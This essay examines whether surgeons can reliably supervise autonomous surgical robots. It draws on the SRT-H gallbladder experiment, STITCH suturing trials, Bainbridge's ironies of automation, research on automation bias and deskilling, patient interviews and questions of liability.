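# Surgeons supervising autonomous robots: takeover, attention, automation bias and loss of skill

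## The surgeon's task when a robot performs part of an operation

In supervised autonomy, a surgical robot carries out a task by itself while a surgeon monitors it and can stop it or take over. So far this happens mostly in laboratories. Robots in ordinary hospital use are teleoperated, meaning that the surgeon moves the instruments from a console. Almost a quarter of all operations in the United States use robots, according to Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), and a surgeon controls their every movement. Research groups have now built robots that perform subtasks on their own. Subtasks are bounded parts of an operation, such as placing a row of stitches, clipping a duct or moving the camera.

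There are practical reasons for the interest in autonomous surgical robots. Hansen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ImitateCholec*, cite a forecast that the United States will be short of about 20,000 general surgeons by 2030. Yip and Das (2017), in *Robot Autonomy for Surgery*, point out that hand tremor and fatigue, which machines don't have, make results vary between surgeons. In *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), a group based largely at London hospitals forecasts that surgeons' work will shift toward supervision and high-level decisions. It is much less clear whether a supervising surgeon would catch the robot's mistakes than whether the robot can suture.

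### From moving the needle to watching it

Yip and Das sort surgical robots by how much the robots depend on the surgeon. Their scale runs from direct control, which includes teleoperation, through shared control and supervised autonomy to full autonomy, where no surgeon takes part during the operation. They knew of no fully autonomous surgical system.

Under teleoperation, the surgeon plans the row of stitches, choosing where each one enters and how tightly to pull it, and controls the needle with hand movements. The robot's computer converts these into joint movements and can filter out tremor. The robot stops when the surgeon stops moving. The surgeon has to watch throughout the stitching because they guide the needle by sight.

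Shared control means that surgeon and robot both contribute to the movement. Yip and Das give the example of the MAKO, an orthopaedic robot that lets the surgeon guide a cutting tool freely until it reaches the edge of the planned cut, where the arm resists. A robot could hold a needle to a planned line of stitches in the same way. In other designs, surgeon and robot take turns. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that took over part of the needle handling during stitching, which reduced total stitching time by 20% on artificial tissue. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026), researchers trained a robot to follow the suture, the assistant's job of managing the loose thread while the surgeon sews. In all of these, the surgeon still plans the row of stitches, does part of the work and can stop much as before,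 but must now also keep track of what the robot is doing.

Under supervised autonomy, the surgeon no longer moves the instruments by hand. The robot proposes a line of stitches or the surgeon marks one, and once the surgeon approves it, the robot drives the needle. The surgeon watches and may give high-level commands. Stopping the robot now takes a deliberate act, and it may be only the start of a takeover, which runs from the first sign of trouble until the surgeon has effective manual control. The surgeon still has to find out where the needle is, what the robot was about to do and which of the finished stitches will hold.

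Hospitals already have a few machines of this type, but they work on easier material. ROBODOC mills a cavity in bone for an implant, following a plan that the surgeon has checked against scans. CyberKnife aims beams of radiation at a tumour. Yip and Das note that bone keeps its shape, so a plan made before the operation still fits during it. Stitching a wound is harder to plan because the edges shift as soon as the first stitch tightens.

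*Rethinking Autonomous Surgery* (Battaglia, Boehm and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes automatic behaviour, where a robot executes fixed movements, from autonomous behaviour, where it changes its plan in response to events. A surgeon who supervises an automatic robot can compare each movement with a plan approved beforehand. If the robot replans after every stitch, the surgeon has no approved plan to compare with and has to judge each change while the robot continues operating.

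### What robots can do now

Engineers often grade surgical robots from Level 0, with no autonomy, to Level 5, a machine that performs whole operations without human input. Most commercial systems are still at Level 0, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*. In 2021, Battaglia and colleagues found that systems in or near clinical use clustered toward the two ends of the range, with teleoperated robots at one end and machines like ROBODOC and CyberKnife toward the other. They suggest that the ends are easier to engineer because the designer either leaves out the machine's intelligence or removes the unpredictable human from the control loop. Systems in which a surgeon and a robot pass work back and forth are harder to design. In their literature search, Battaglia and colleagues also found no study of how full or partial autonomy affects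 patients' outcomes.

In the laboratory the range is wider. Colan and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of robots that assist a surgeon autonomously and found that about 70% concerned guidance of the camera. Artificial tissue served as the test bed in 62% of the studies, computer simulation in 19% and animal tissue outside the body in 19%. (The reviewers selected for tests of these types, so the lack of living subjects partly reflects their criteria.)

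Robots have a longer record in stitching. Axel Krieger's team built the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), which sews severed ends of bowel together. TagTeam's *Experimental surgery performed by AI-driven surgical robot* reports that STAR operated successfully on a live pig in 2022. It needed specially marked tissue and followed a predetermined plan, according to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*. Robots that learn to stitch by trial and error are less advanced. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review of such systems, treats one platform as an advance because it completes multi-stitch tasks from start to finish more than half the time.

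### The gallbladder experiment of 2025

The best-known demonstration of a longer piece of surgery comes from Johns Hopkins University. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a robot completed the clipping and cutting phase of a gallbladder removal on all eight pig gallbladders tested, outside the body. The robot was a research version of the da Vinci, the standard teleoperated surgical robot, controlled by software called the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT-H).

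Two tubes connect the gallbladder to the body: the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery. The robot had to grasp the neck of the gallbladder, place three clips on the first tube, cut it, and then clip and cut the second in the same way. Hansen and colleagues divide this phase into 17 tasks, counting each return of the instrument to its starting position as a task.

Two neural networks controlled the robot. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the study, reports that the high-level network took in the five latest camera frames every three seconds and wrote the next instruction, such as "place second clip on left tube". It also indicated whether something needed correcting and, if so, wrote a corrective instruction, such as to move the right arm to the right. The low-level network turned whichever instruction applied into about two seconds of motion. Both networks had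 learned by imitating roughly 18,000 recorded demonstrations, many of which began with the instruments deliberately misplaced so that the robot would learn to recover.

The robot's ability to recover from its mistakes turned out to matter. Videos on the project page of *SRT-H* (2025) show it missing a grasp, overshooting with the clip applier and, in one case, aiming a clip at both tubes at once before the high-level network corrected it. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* gives the correction flag an accuracy of 95%. At one judgement every three seconds, that would come to about one wrong flag a minute if the same accuracy held throughout an operation. The robot still finished because it soon made another judgement. A supervising surgeon who sees the clip applier close in on both tubes has to decide whether the robot is about to correct the mistake, since stepping in every time would defeat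 the purpose of having the robot work autonomously.

Kim and colleagues describe the robot as working "without human intervention". Nobody corrected it during the eight runs, but it paused so that a person could load a new clip or swap the clip applier for scissors, a job that normally falls to a surgical nurse. The sequence of six clips and two cuts implies about seven such pauses per gallbladder. People may also have prepared the tissue before the robot started. Hansen and colleagues write that, for the training recordings, they first dissected the tissue until both tubes were in clear view, fixed it in position with a third robotic arm, and excluded about 10% of specimens because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct. Their account doesn't cover the eight test runs, but a robot whose first task is to grasp an already exposed gallbladder presumably needed similar preparation.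 If so, people had already exercised a good part of the surgical judgement before the autonomous phase, by finding the two tubes and deciding that the anatomy was safe to proceed with.

Press coverage has confused some of these details. A November 2025 interview with Krieger in Medical Design Briefs uses the name STAR for the gallbladder robot, but STAR is the earlier stitching robot. Krieger also says there that the robot was trained on videos of expert surgeons, whereas Hansen and colleagues report that two non-clinical research assistants, trained by a surgical resident, gave the demonstrations. ZME Science repeats a Johns Hopkins researcher's remark to the Guardian that the robot had done "really a full procedure". The evidence supports the narrower claim made by Kim and colleagues, that the robot performed a step of a procedure autonomously.

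Eight successes are also a small number, since a robot that failed in one operation out of ten would still complete eight in a row 43% of the time. The robot in the experiment operated on tissue that neither bled nor moved with breathing, and in a preliminary comparison it worked about 41% more slowly than an expert surgeon. The experiment provides even less evidence about supervision, because nobody had to take over and so it did not test how well a surgeon would have done it.

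Krieger named live animals as the next step, and other groups have since published work in living subjects. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) reports that a humanoid robot removed the gallbladders of two live pigs. A person teleoperated that robot from a console, so the study is about new hardware and has little to do with autonomy. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* is more relevant, because it describes a robot that managed the camera by itself through complete soft-tissue operations in living subjects. Subjective workload was lower than with a human assistant. But the surgeon in those trials was still operating and would notice a badly aimed camera because it interfered with the work, whereas a surgeon who watches a robot cut has no task of their own to alert them to a problem.

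### What it takes to catch an error

The terms for that surgeon's difficulties come from research on people who work with automated machines. *Situation awareness* is perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. For the row of stitches, this means seeing the needle, knowing that this is the sixth stitch of ten and expecting the thread to tighten. *Workload* is the mental and physical demand of a task relative to the person's capacity. The *vigilance decrement* is people's tendency to detect fewer rare events the longer they monitor. *Automation bias* is favouring a machine's output over other evidence, either by following wrong advice or by missing what the machine did not flag. *Deskilling* is a person's loss of a skill after a machine takes over the task that used it.

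Suppose that the robot takes too shallow a bite on one side of the wound, so that the sixth stitch will tear out under tension. For the surgeon to put this right, four things have to happen:

1. The surgeon notices that something about the stitch is off. A vigilance decrement works against this.
2. The surgeon judges it correctly, as a fault and not as harmless variation or a slip that the robot will fix. Automation bias pulls the other way, above all if the display reports a good stitch.
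3. The surgeon acts in time, before the thread tightens and tears the tissue.
4. The surgeon removes the stitch and sews the rest of the row by hand, which takes a skill that deskilling may have worn down.

Some errors require less of the surgeon. If the robot is about to clip the wrong tube, the surgeon can prevent the harm by pressing stop, and needs manual skill only to finish the operation. A robot that recognises its own uncertainty and requests help would make errors easier to notice. When the robot does not detect a fault and a person must repair it, the surgeon has to succeed at all four steps.

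A surgeon who is good at noticing a robot's errors, judging them, acting in time and repairing them can still let many through. Suppose a surgeon succeeds at each of the four 90% of the time, and success at one makes success at another neither more nor less likely. Out of 100 errors, the surgeon notices 90, judges 81 of those correctly, acts in time on about 73 and repairs about 66 (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656). About a third of the errors get through. Raising one of the four rates to 99% increases the share repaired only to 72%, while lowering one to 50% reduces it to 36%. The 90% is not taken from any study, so these figures don't measure how good surgeons are.

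The four abilities are probably not independent either, because the same circumstances can affect several of them at once. Bleeding hides the needle, makes a bad stitch harder to recognise, leaves less time and makes sewing by hand more difficult. A surgeon who waits to be sure of an error also has less time left to act. If each ability still succeeds for 90% of all errors, the share of errors caught could be anywhere from 60%, if the failures never coincide, to 90%, if they always do.

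The average can also hide how often the surgeon misses errors in hard conditions. If half of the robot's errors occur in easy conditions, where the surgeon manages each of the four 99% of the time, and half in hard conditions, where the surgeon manages each 81% of the time, each ability still averages 90%. The share of errors caught rises slightly, to 70%, but the surgeon catches 96% of errors in easy conditions and 43% in hard ones.

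## The case that a supervising surgeon keeps patients safe

Few people who supervise machines are as well placed to do it as a surgeon. The surgeon can perform the robot's task by hand and has probably done so hundreds of times. They are in the room, watching one machine work on one patient, and can stop it at any moment. They also answer for the result, which gives them a strong reason to pay attention. In the illustrative case, a supervisor who succeeds 90% of the time at each of four steps (noticing, judging, stopping and repairing an error) lets about a third of errors through. People who trust this arrangement would expect a surgeon to succeed far more often at each step.

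Hari, Kim and colleagues write in *STITCH* (2024) that surgery has a vast number of rare but dangerous situations and that a single failure can kill, so fully autonomous robots may be a very long way off. Engineers can't test a robot on situations that nobody has thought of, but a surgeon may know what to do in one. Battaglia and colleagues (2021) call the ability to deal with the unexpected the ultimate benchmark for comparing a robot with a human, and conclude that a human in the control loop is critical, at least in the near term. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, called the idea of a robot substitute for the surgeon "a real stretch" in 2015 because surgeons keep inventing instruments and techniques, as quoted in Nautilus' *Will Robot Surgeons Ever Be Creative*.

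Robots have improved considerably since 2015. The gallbladder robot at Johns Hopkins recovered from its own missed grasps, but its training had included similar errors. The argument for a human supervisor concerns problems the designers did not anticipate.

### Augmented dexterity

Goldberg and Gary Guthart, then chief executive of the da Vinci's maker, Intuitive Surgical, turned this position into a proposal they call augmented dexterity, published in *Science Robotics* in 2024. The robot draws its planned movements over the live image of the operation, and the surgeon reviews the plan, changes it if necessary and approves it. The robot then carries it out while the surgeon watches and steps in when needed (HospiMedica, *Robots to Play Larger Role in Surgery Due to Recent AI Developments*, 2024). The robot handles subtasks such as suturing and debridement (the removal of dead or damaged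 tissue), while the surgeon keeps control of critical decisions and complex manoeuvres (Buntz, *Beyond manual control*, 2024).

Goldberg and Guthart base their case on differences in manual skill. In their abstract, reprinted in *Article intro* (2024), they write that dexterity often separates good surgeons from great ones, and that a robot could bring good surgeons up to the level of the best. Some laboratory evidence suggests that robots can be that dexterous. *MACAW* (2026) cites an experiment in which a robot succeeded every time at peg transfer, a training exercise in moving small objects between pegs, and outperformed a trained surgeon. But this is weak evidence about how well robots handle tissue, which can bleed and tear.

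The name "augmented dexterity" is partly a matter of presentation. *MACAW* and *AGRO-SUVIDE* (2026), two papers on robotic debridement, both describe it as a more palatable alternative to "supervised autonomy". The robot still moves the instruments by itself during the subtask. Intuitive also has a commercial interest in the idea, since it sells the robots that would use it.

Unlike plain supervised autonomy, the proposal limits how much the robot does before the surgeon has another decision to make. This could help the surgeon in several ways. A plan for one row of stitches is small enough to inspect in full before the robot moves. The surgeon knows roughly what can go wrong in a row of stitches, and therefore where to look, and can check the finished row before allowing the next step. The surgeon also still makes the hardest judgements, such as which tube is the cystic duct.

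A bounded subtask also lets engineers build checks into the software. *AGRO-SUVIDE* divides debridement into skills, each with explicit conditions that must hold before it starts and after it ends. In STITCH, the suturing system that Hari and colleagues built in Goldberg's laboratory, the robot compares the needle's position before and after pulling it out of the tissue. If the end of the needle has moved less than 2 cm, the robot tries again, up to five times. This check catches a missed grasp, but it would not catch a stitch that took too shallow a bite of tissue, because the needle would come out just as far.

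Hari and colleagues tested STITCH on a wound in artificial tissue, with 15 trials of each version of the system. Working alone, the robot placed an average of 2.93 stitches before it failed, and it never closed the whole wound. In another version, the robot could request help from a supervising surgeon up to twice per trial. Each time, the surgeon made a single recovery movement and immediately gave control back. With this help, the average rose to 4.47 stitches, and the robot closed the whole wound in a fifth of the trials.

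So a small amount of human help made a real difference. But the robot requested that help, so the trials tested what a surgeon can add when asked, not whether a surgeon would have spotted a fault unprompted. *STITCH 2.0* (2025), a successor, has new methods for tracking the needle and managing the thread, so these figures describe an early version. They also suggest that a bounded subtask can take a long time. Without help, the robot took about 159 seconds per stitch, so a surgeon would have to watch for about 16 minutes while it sewed a row of six.

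### Less operating, more overseeing

One objection to relying on a supervising surgeon is that the surgeon's role will shrink as robots improve, until no real supervisor is left. In 2017, Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed a scale of autonomy for medical robots, from Level 0 to Level 5, and claimed that human oversight falls as autonomy rises. Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2021) disagree. In *A human in the loop in surgery automation*, they argue that the surgeon performs less of the operation but does more oversight, in the ordinary sense of supervising someone's work.

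*The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2022) lists work that people still do around even the most autonomous surgical robots. They have to choose among the strategies the robot proposes, load the scans, enter the patient's details and place the sensors. They also have to position the patient correctly, because the robot can't detect that the patient is lying wrongly.

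Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues cite a finding that incorrect configuration and settings account for nearly 43% of equipment-related failures in surgery, and take it as evidence that human responsibility doesn't disappear. Engineers can draw the opposite lesson from the same kind of evidence and try to remove people because they cause so many of the failures. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues acknowledge that such findings have encouraged research in that direction. Their argument makes it likely that surgeons will keep supervising robots for a long time, but a list of roles can't show how well surgeons will do it.

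Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues also point out that it can be hard to hold the surgeon responsible for the result. Suppose that a robot stalls without hurting anyone, but the patient comes to harm because an inexperienced surgeon is slow to take over. A court would struggle to divide the blame, they argue, because the surgeon could reply that the manufacturer's training was inadequate. They propose standard terms, modelled on those that exporters and importers use, to fix who is responsible at each stage. Without something like these terms, a surgeon might expect to share the blame with the manufacturer and the hospital, even where the law requires a human overseer. That would weaken the surgeon's incentive to watch closely.

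### Supervising a resident and supervising a robot

In teaching hospitals, the senior surgeon responsible for the patient (the attending) already supervises surgeons in training (residents) as they do part of an operation. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues want surgeons to learn to supervise semi-autonomous robots the way attendings supervise residents. They offer this as a model for training and do not report how many of a resident's errors attendings catch. Still, the comparison is probably the best argument that supervision can work, though it holds better at some points of an operation than at others.

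It holds well before the operation starts. The attending knows what the resident has done before and hands over harder parts as the resident improves. A hospital could do the same with a robot, by starting it on short rows of stitches in easy tissue. The robot might even be easier to assess, because every copy of the same software should have similar weaknesses, and a failure in one hospital could warn all the others. (An update could change those weaknesses overnight, which rarely happens with residents.)

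The robot's plan can also be clearer than a resident's. A resident can say "I'm going to start here and work down", but an overlay on the live image shows exactly where each stitch will go. The resident is better at giving reasons. When an attending asks "what's that?", the answer shows whether the resident has understood the anatomy or is guessing. A display of the gallbladder robot's written instructions, such as "place second clip on left tube", could show the surgeon what the robot was about to do, but not why it had classified that tube as the left one or whether it had nearly classified it differently.

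A resident's hesitation is harder to replace. A resident who isn't sure tends to slow down, probe the tissue or look up, usually before cutting. STITCH does something that looks similar. If the needle doesn't turn as expected while passing between grippers, the robot pulls back, shifts sideways by less than half a centimetre and tries again. A surgeon would rightly take this as a sign of trouble, but it comes after the grasp has failed.

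At other moments STITCH gives no such sign. It drives the needle into the tissue without visual feedback, because the tissue and the gripper hide much of the needle, so it can't slow down when the needle starts to go astray. Insertion accounted for 8 of the 15 failures when the robot worked alone. A robot could produce a warning if its designers gave it a good measure of uncertainty, but without one the surgeon can't count on a warning from the robot the way they can from most residents.

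Two further differences make the attending's job easier. The attending often helps with the operation, for example by holding tissue out of the resident's way, which keeps their attention on the work. Attendings were also once residents and made many of the same mistakes. A surgeon supervising a robot would have to learn where it tends to go wrong by seeing it fail or studying its record. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues found that existing courses mostly teach surgeons how to use a particular robot correctly, which is poor preparation for anticipating its mistakes.

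### What patients expect of the surgeon

Some patients make the comparison with trainees too. Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026), in *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, interviewed 50 adults who had had surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Some likened being told about a robot to being told that a trainee would take part. They wanted to know who or what would be operating, and how experienced it was.

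The interviews took place by video call between April and July 2025 and typically lasted 45 to 60 minutes. The researchers first described current surgical robots and the semi-autonomous ones in development, then asked 32 open and 7 closed questions. Two or more researchers coded the transcripts for themes. The team deliberately recruited more women and members of minorities. Fewer than one in ten of the 572 patients contacted took part, and all of them were answering about a hypothetical operation. The researchers' opening description presented several benefits of semi-autonomous surgery, which may have made participants more favourable to it.

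Of the 50, 56% were "quite a bit" or "extremely" willing to have semi-autonomous surgery. Their willingness depended on what the robot would control. 43% were that willing to let it control the instruments (the abstract gives 46%), and 14% to let it make decisions that could leave the patient disabled. This is close to the division of labour that Goldberg and Guthart propose, in which the robot carries out movements and the surgeon makes the decisions.

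All the participants expected the surgeon to be physically present, even while the robot did the work. They wanted the surgeon to stay actively involved, adapt to changes during the operation and intervene if necessary. Goldberg and Guthart suggest using augmented dexterity to let surgeons help from a distance, which could conflict with the participants' expectation unless another surgeon stays in the room.

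The patients did not assume that the surgeon could rescue them. Wu and colleagues report that 74% wanted to know how the surgeon would fix a robot failure. One woman worried about a glitch that "might make it too late for the surgeon to correct". Another asked, "does the surgeon actually know how to finish the surgery?" These fears are not evidence about surgeons, but they show that some patients' consent would depend on the surgeon's ability to take over, not just on the surgeon's presence.

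### What has to be true for this to work

A supervising surgeon can keep patients safe only if all four conditions for catching an error hold often enough, including on bad days. To notice an error, the surgeon has to keep watching through many stitches that go well, and the error has to be visible on the screen. Expertise helps the surgeon recognise a bad stitch, but only if the surgeon is looking at it, and it is less obvious that expertise helps anyone keep looking.

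To judge the error correctly, a surgeon must be able to apply skill in performing an operation to assessing how a robot performs it. This seems plausible for a torn edge or a loose thread. It is less certain when the robot moves smoothly toward the wrong place and the overlay shows the plan the surgeon approved a minute earlier, because the surgeon would then have to overrule the robot and reverse their own approval.

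Approving the plan has a large advantage because it lets the surgeon catch some errors before there is any time pressure. For illustration, if approval removed half of all errors and the surgeon repaired 66% of the rest, 17 errors in 100 would get through instead of 34. But approval can only remove errors that are already in the plan. When an error arises during the operation, such as a needle slipping halfway through the tissue, the surgeon has to act between the first visible sign and the harm, because a stop button does little once the needle has entered a blood vessel.

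The surgeon must also still be able to finish the operation by hand. That is a safe assumption for the first surgeons who supervise such a robot, because they learned to sew before it existed. Later surgeons may be less able to do so, because the robot may have closed most of the wounds they would otherwise have practised on.

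## The case that supervision fails when it is needed

The loss of practice that later surgeons may face is part of a wider problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper is about people who run industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argues that automation leaves the operator with a job that only someone already controlling the process could do well. She reports no experiment of her own and does not discuss medicine, so her argument applies to surgery only to the extent that its premises hold there.

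### From the control room to a row of stitches

Bainbridge begins by observing that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator those they cannot work out how to automate. A stitching robot would sew the clean, straight wounds and leave the surgeon the torn edges and the needles lost behind folds of tissue. Surgeons have always had to deal with these problems, but they used to get plenty of practice on easy stitches first.

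Her next premise is that manual skill fades without use. Experienced operators move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators overshoot and correct, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argues that an expert who has only been monitoring may have become inexperienced again, and may struggle to tell a fault in the plant from their own clumsy control. Similarly, a surgeon who takes over and sees the thread tear the tissue could be unsure whether the tissue is fragile or they pulled too hard. Takeovers also tend to come when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

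The more reliable a robot is, the less practice a surgeon gets at repairing its mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that a surgeon used to sew 18 stitches a week, and that a robot now sews them and makes one faulty stitch in 500. The surgeon would have a stitch to repair about every 28 weeks. If engineers made the robot ten times as reliable, the gap would grow to more than five years. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people.

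Operators also need to know the current state of the process, which takes time to learn. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their turn, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A surgeon who has watched a robot sew five stitches may know much less about where the tissue was thin, or which stitch sits too close to the edge, than one who sewed them by hand. If the sixth stitch goes wrong, the surgeon has to act on that limited knowledge.

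Watching closely could make up for some of this, but Bainbridge doubts that people can do it for long. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, she writes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. If so, the surgeon's motivation would not be enough. Making the surgeon confirm each stitch with a button would not help much either, because the surgeon could press it without paying attention, just as Bainbridge says operators can log numbers without noticing what they are.

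Even an attentive supervisor may not know when to object. Designers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check it. Goldberg and Guthart's case for augmented dexterity has the same problem, because they hope a robot will raise good surgeons to the level of the best. If the robot places a stitch where a good surgeon would not, the surgeon can't easily tell whether it is a mistake or better technique. The problem is smaller for gross errors, because a surgeon doesn't need to sew better than the robot to see that it has missed the tissue.

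Bainbridge adds that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. A robot that replans after every stitch might compensate, a little at a time, for a slight mismatch between the two edges of a wound. Each stitch would look acceptable until the last ones could not bring the edges together. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but engineers usually consider a surgical robot's ability to adapt a strength.

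### Why experience may not protect a surgeon

Bainbridge's half-hour limit concerns people with little to do except watch. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey considered people who have other work as well. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), they reviewed studies of automation bias and of complacency, which means checking an automated system too little, and concluded that both depend on how people divide their limited attention.

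Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. People shift their attention from the machine that seems to work without them to the tasks that won't get done otherwise. This is usually sensible. Skipping a check on a reliable machine rarely has consequences, so people learn that it is safe and do it more. Automation bias is similar. A person who has the machine's answer gives less attention to evidence that would contradict it, and may look straight at that evidence without taking it in.

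Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and training or instructions did not prevent automation bias. Their account suggests that practice fails because people who spend hours with a reliable machine mostly learn that checking finds nothing, and that instructions fail because telling people to stay alert does not give them more attention to divide among tasks. Practice in which the machine sometimes fails might work better, since it would give people a reason to check.

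The reviewed studies did not involve surgeons watching autonomous robots, but similar demands on attention are easy to imagine in an operating room. While the robot sews, the surgeon may be talking to the anaesthetist, teaching a resident or looking for bleeding elsewhere. Giving the surgeon something to do is an obvious remedy for boredom, but a manual task also competes for attention. Holding tissue aside, as an attending does for a resident, probably helps only if it keeps the surgeon's eyes on the needle.

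In a lecture to a surgical society, published as *The digital scalpel* (O'Keeffe, 2026), Derek O'Keeffe of the University of Galway said the risk is that surgeons will trust AI too much rather than too little. He argued by analogy with aviation, mainly about software that identifies anatomy, and offered no new evidence about surgeons.

### The moral crumple zone

When supervision fails, the human supervisor may be blamed for more than they could control. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studied accidents in automated systems, introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this problem. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how people may attribute responsibility for an action to a human who had limited control over the automated system involved. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary from EPIC, an organisation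 for ethnographers in industry, the nearest human operator likewise absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the Air France crash of 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, suddenly flying by hand, stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but the system also contributed by handing them control at the most confusing moment, after years in which automation had done most of the flying.

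A surgeon supervising a robot is in a similar position. They are the nearest human, patients expect them to step in, and a recording of the operation would show exactly when they should have. Someone who replays the video knowing that the sixth stitch tore out can easily see the shallow bite, but the surgeon had to spot it among many good ones without knowing that anything was wrong.

### What the law asks of the surgeon

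The Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES) published a white paper on these questions in June 2026. In *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) divide responsibility among three parties:

- The surgeon remains the final decision-maker and must meet the standard of care. A surgeon who follows a flawed recommendation that a reasonably prudent surgeon would have recognised as wrong can be negligent.
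- The manufacturer can be liable for a defective design, inadequate testing or a failure to warn users of known limits.
- The hospital must vet the system, keep it updated, monitor its performance and withdraw it if it performs poorly. Failures here can also count as negligence.

A court could hold all three liable for the same injury, so in principle this is not a moral crumple zone, but the surgeon may still carry more than a fair share of the liability. Hashimoto and colleagues note that courts have been reluctant to let doctors blame a tool, and that companies that supply hospitals can shift risk through disclaimers and indemnity clauses. They also report that surgeons generally accept ultimate responsibility as "captain of the ship". There is little formal precedent, so nobody knows how a court would treat a case involving an autonomous robot.

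The white paper deals mostly with software that gives advice. A surgeon can often take a minute to check a recommendation against the scans, but not to check a needle that is already moving through tissue. The legal standard is the care that a reasonably competent practitioner would provide "under similar circumstances", so the supervising surgeon's duty depends largely on what a court counts as similar. If the court compares them with a surgeon who sews by hand, and who would see and correct a poor stitch while making it, the duty exceeds what someone watching a robot can do. If it compares them with other competent surgeons who have watched a robot sew for 20 minutes, the duty can be met, but some injuries will occur for which no surgeon was negligent, and the patient would have to seek compensation from the manufacturer or the hospital.

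*Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) warns against using the surgeon as a "liability sink" for failures outside meaningful clinical control. Yet it also lists recognising failure and rescuing the patient among the duties that a surgeon cannot delegate, and Bainbridge expected monitoring to weaken the abilities these duties require. Such a duty is fair only if someone has checked that surgeons can perform it with the robot in question.

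Leivaditis and colleagues cite a survey on errors made with the help of AI, in which 66% of the American public and 57% of physicians held the clinician responsible. Physicians were more likely than the public to also blame the vendor (44% against 33%). The survey suggests that surgeons should expect patients to blame them first. That blame isn't necessarily misplaced, since a clinician could often have caught the bad advice.

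Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control*, argue that a surgeon could rebut blame by showing that they had carefully carried out their supervisory duties. They also argue that control is meaningful only if the surgeon has enough time and information to make an informed judgement, so merely approving whatever the robot does would not count. The hospital therefore has a reason to establish beforehand what the surgeon can see and how long they have to react. A surgeon would still find it hard to prove that they were paying attention to a stitch they missed.

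Ficuciello and colleagues also note that one reason to automate microsurgery, such as joining tiny blood vessels, is to let less experienced surgeons offer it. But they suggest that only highly experienced microsurgeons may be able to supervise the robot properly. If so, the surgeons who most need the robot would be the least able to catch its mistakes.

### How far short, slow subtasks answer the argument

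Defenders of the supervising surgeon can reply that the work differs from watching control-room dials that may not move all night. A robot that sews one row at a time needs watching only for short periods, and between rows the surgeon makes decisions and operates by hand. Current robots are also slow. The STITCH robot takes about 16 minutes to sew a row of six stitches, well within Bainbridge's half-hour limit, and the needle is moving for much of that time.

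This reply is strongest against the premises about attention and knowledge of the current state. A surgeon who dissected the tissue ten minutes ago already knows a lot about it, and each new plan to approve is a reason to look again. These advantages shrink as robots take on more subtasks, because several 16-minute periods in a row could add up to an afternoon of watching. Movement in the picture also doesn't guarantee that the surgeon will attend to the right detail, since the needle moves whether the stitch is good or bad.

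Bainbridge herself allowed for easier cases. She recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and inexpensive, and thought manual shutdown workable if the process could be left for several minutes while the operator worked out the problem. A half-closed wound that isn't bleeding can often wait that long. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. Where none was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she said the process should not be built. Even a slow robot can cause a failure this urgent, because a slowly moving needle can still puncture a vessel, and the surgeon then has only as long as the bleeding allows. Surgeons could therefore agree to supervise a robot closing a wound but refuse to supervise one working next to a large artery.

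Splitting the operation into subtasks does less to preserve skill. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, and a surgeon who still does the dissection gets plenty of practice with the instruments. But dissection doesn't give practice in sewing, and if the robot sews every routine row of stitches, the surgeon will be least practised at the task they may have to take over. A hospital could have surgeons sew some rows by hand, but it would lose part of the robot's benefit.

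The reply also leaves two other premises unanswered. The robot still does the easy stitches and leaves the hard ones to the surgeon, even when the row is short. And if the robot sews better than the surgeon, the surgeon still has trouble telling an unusual stitch from a wrong one.

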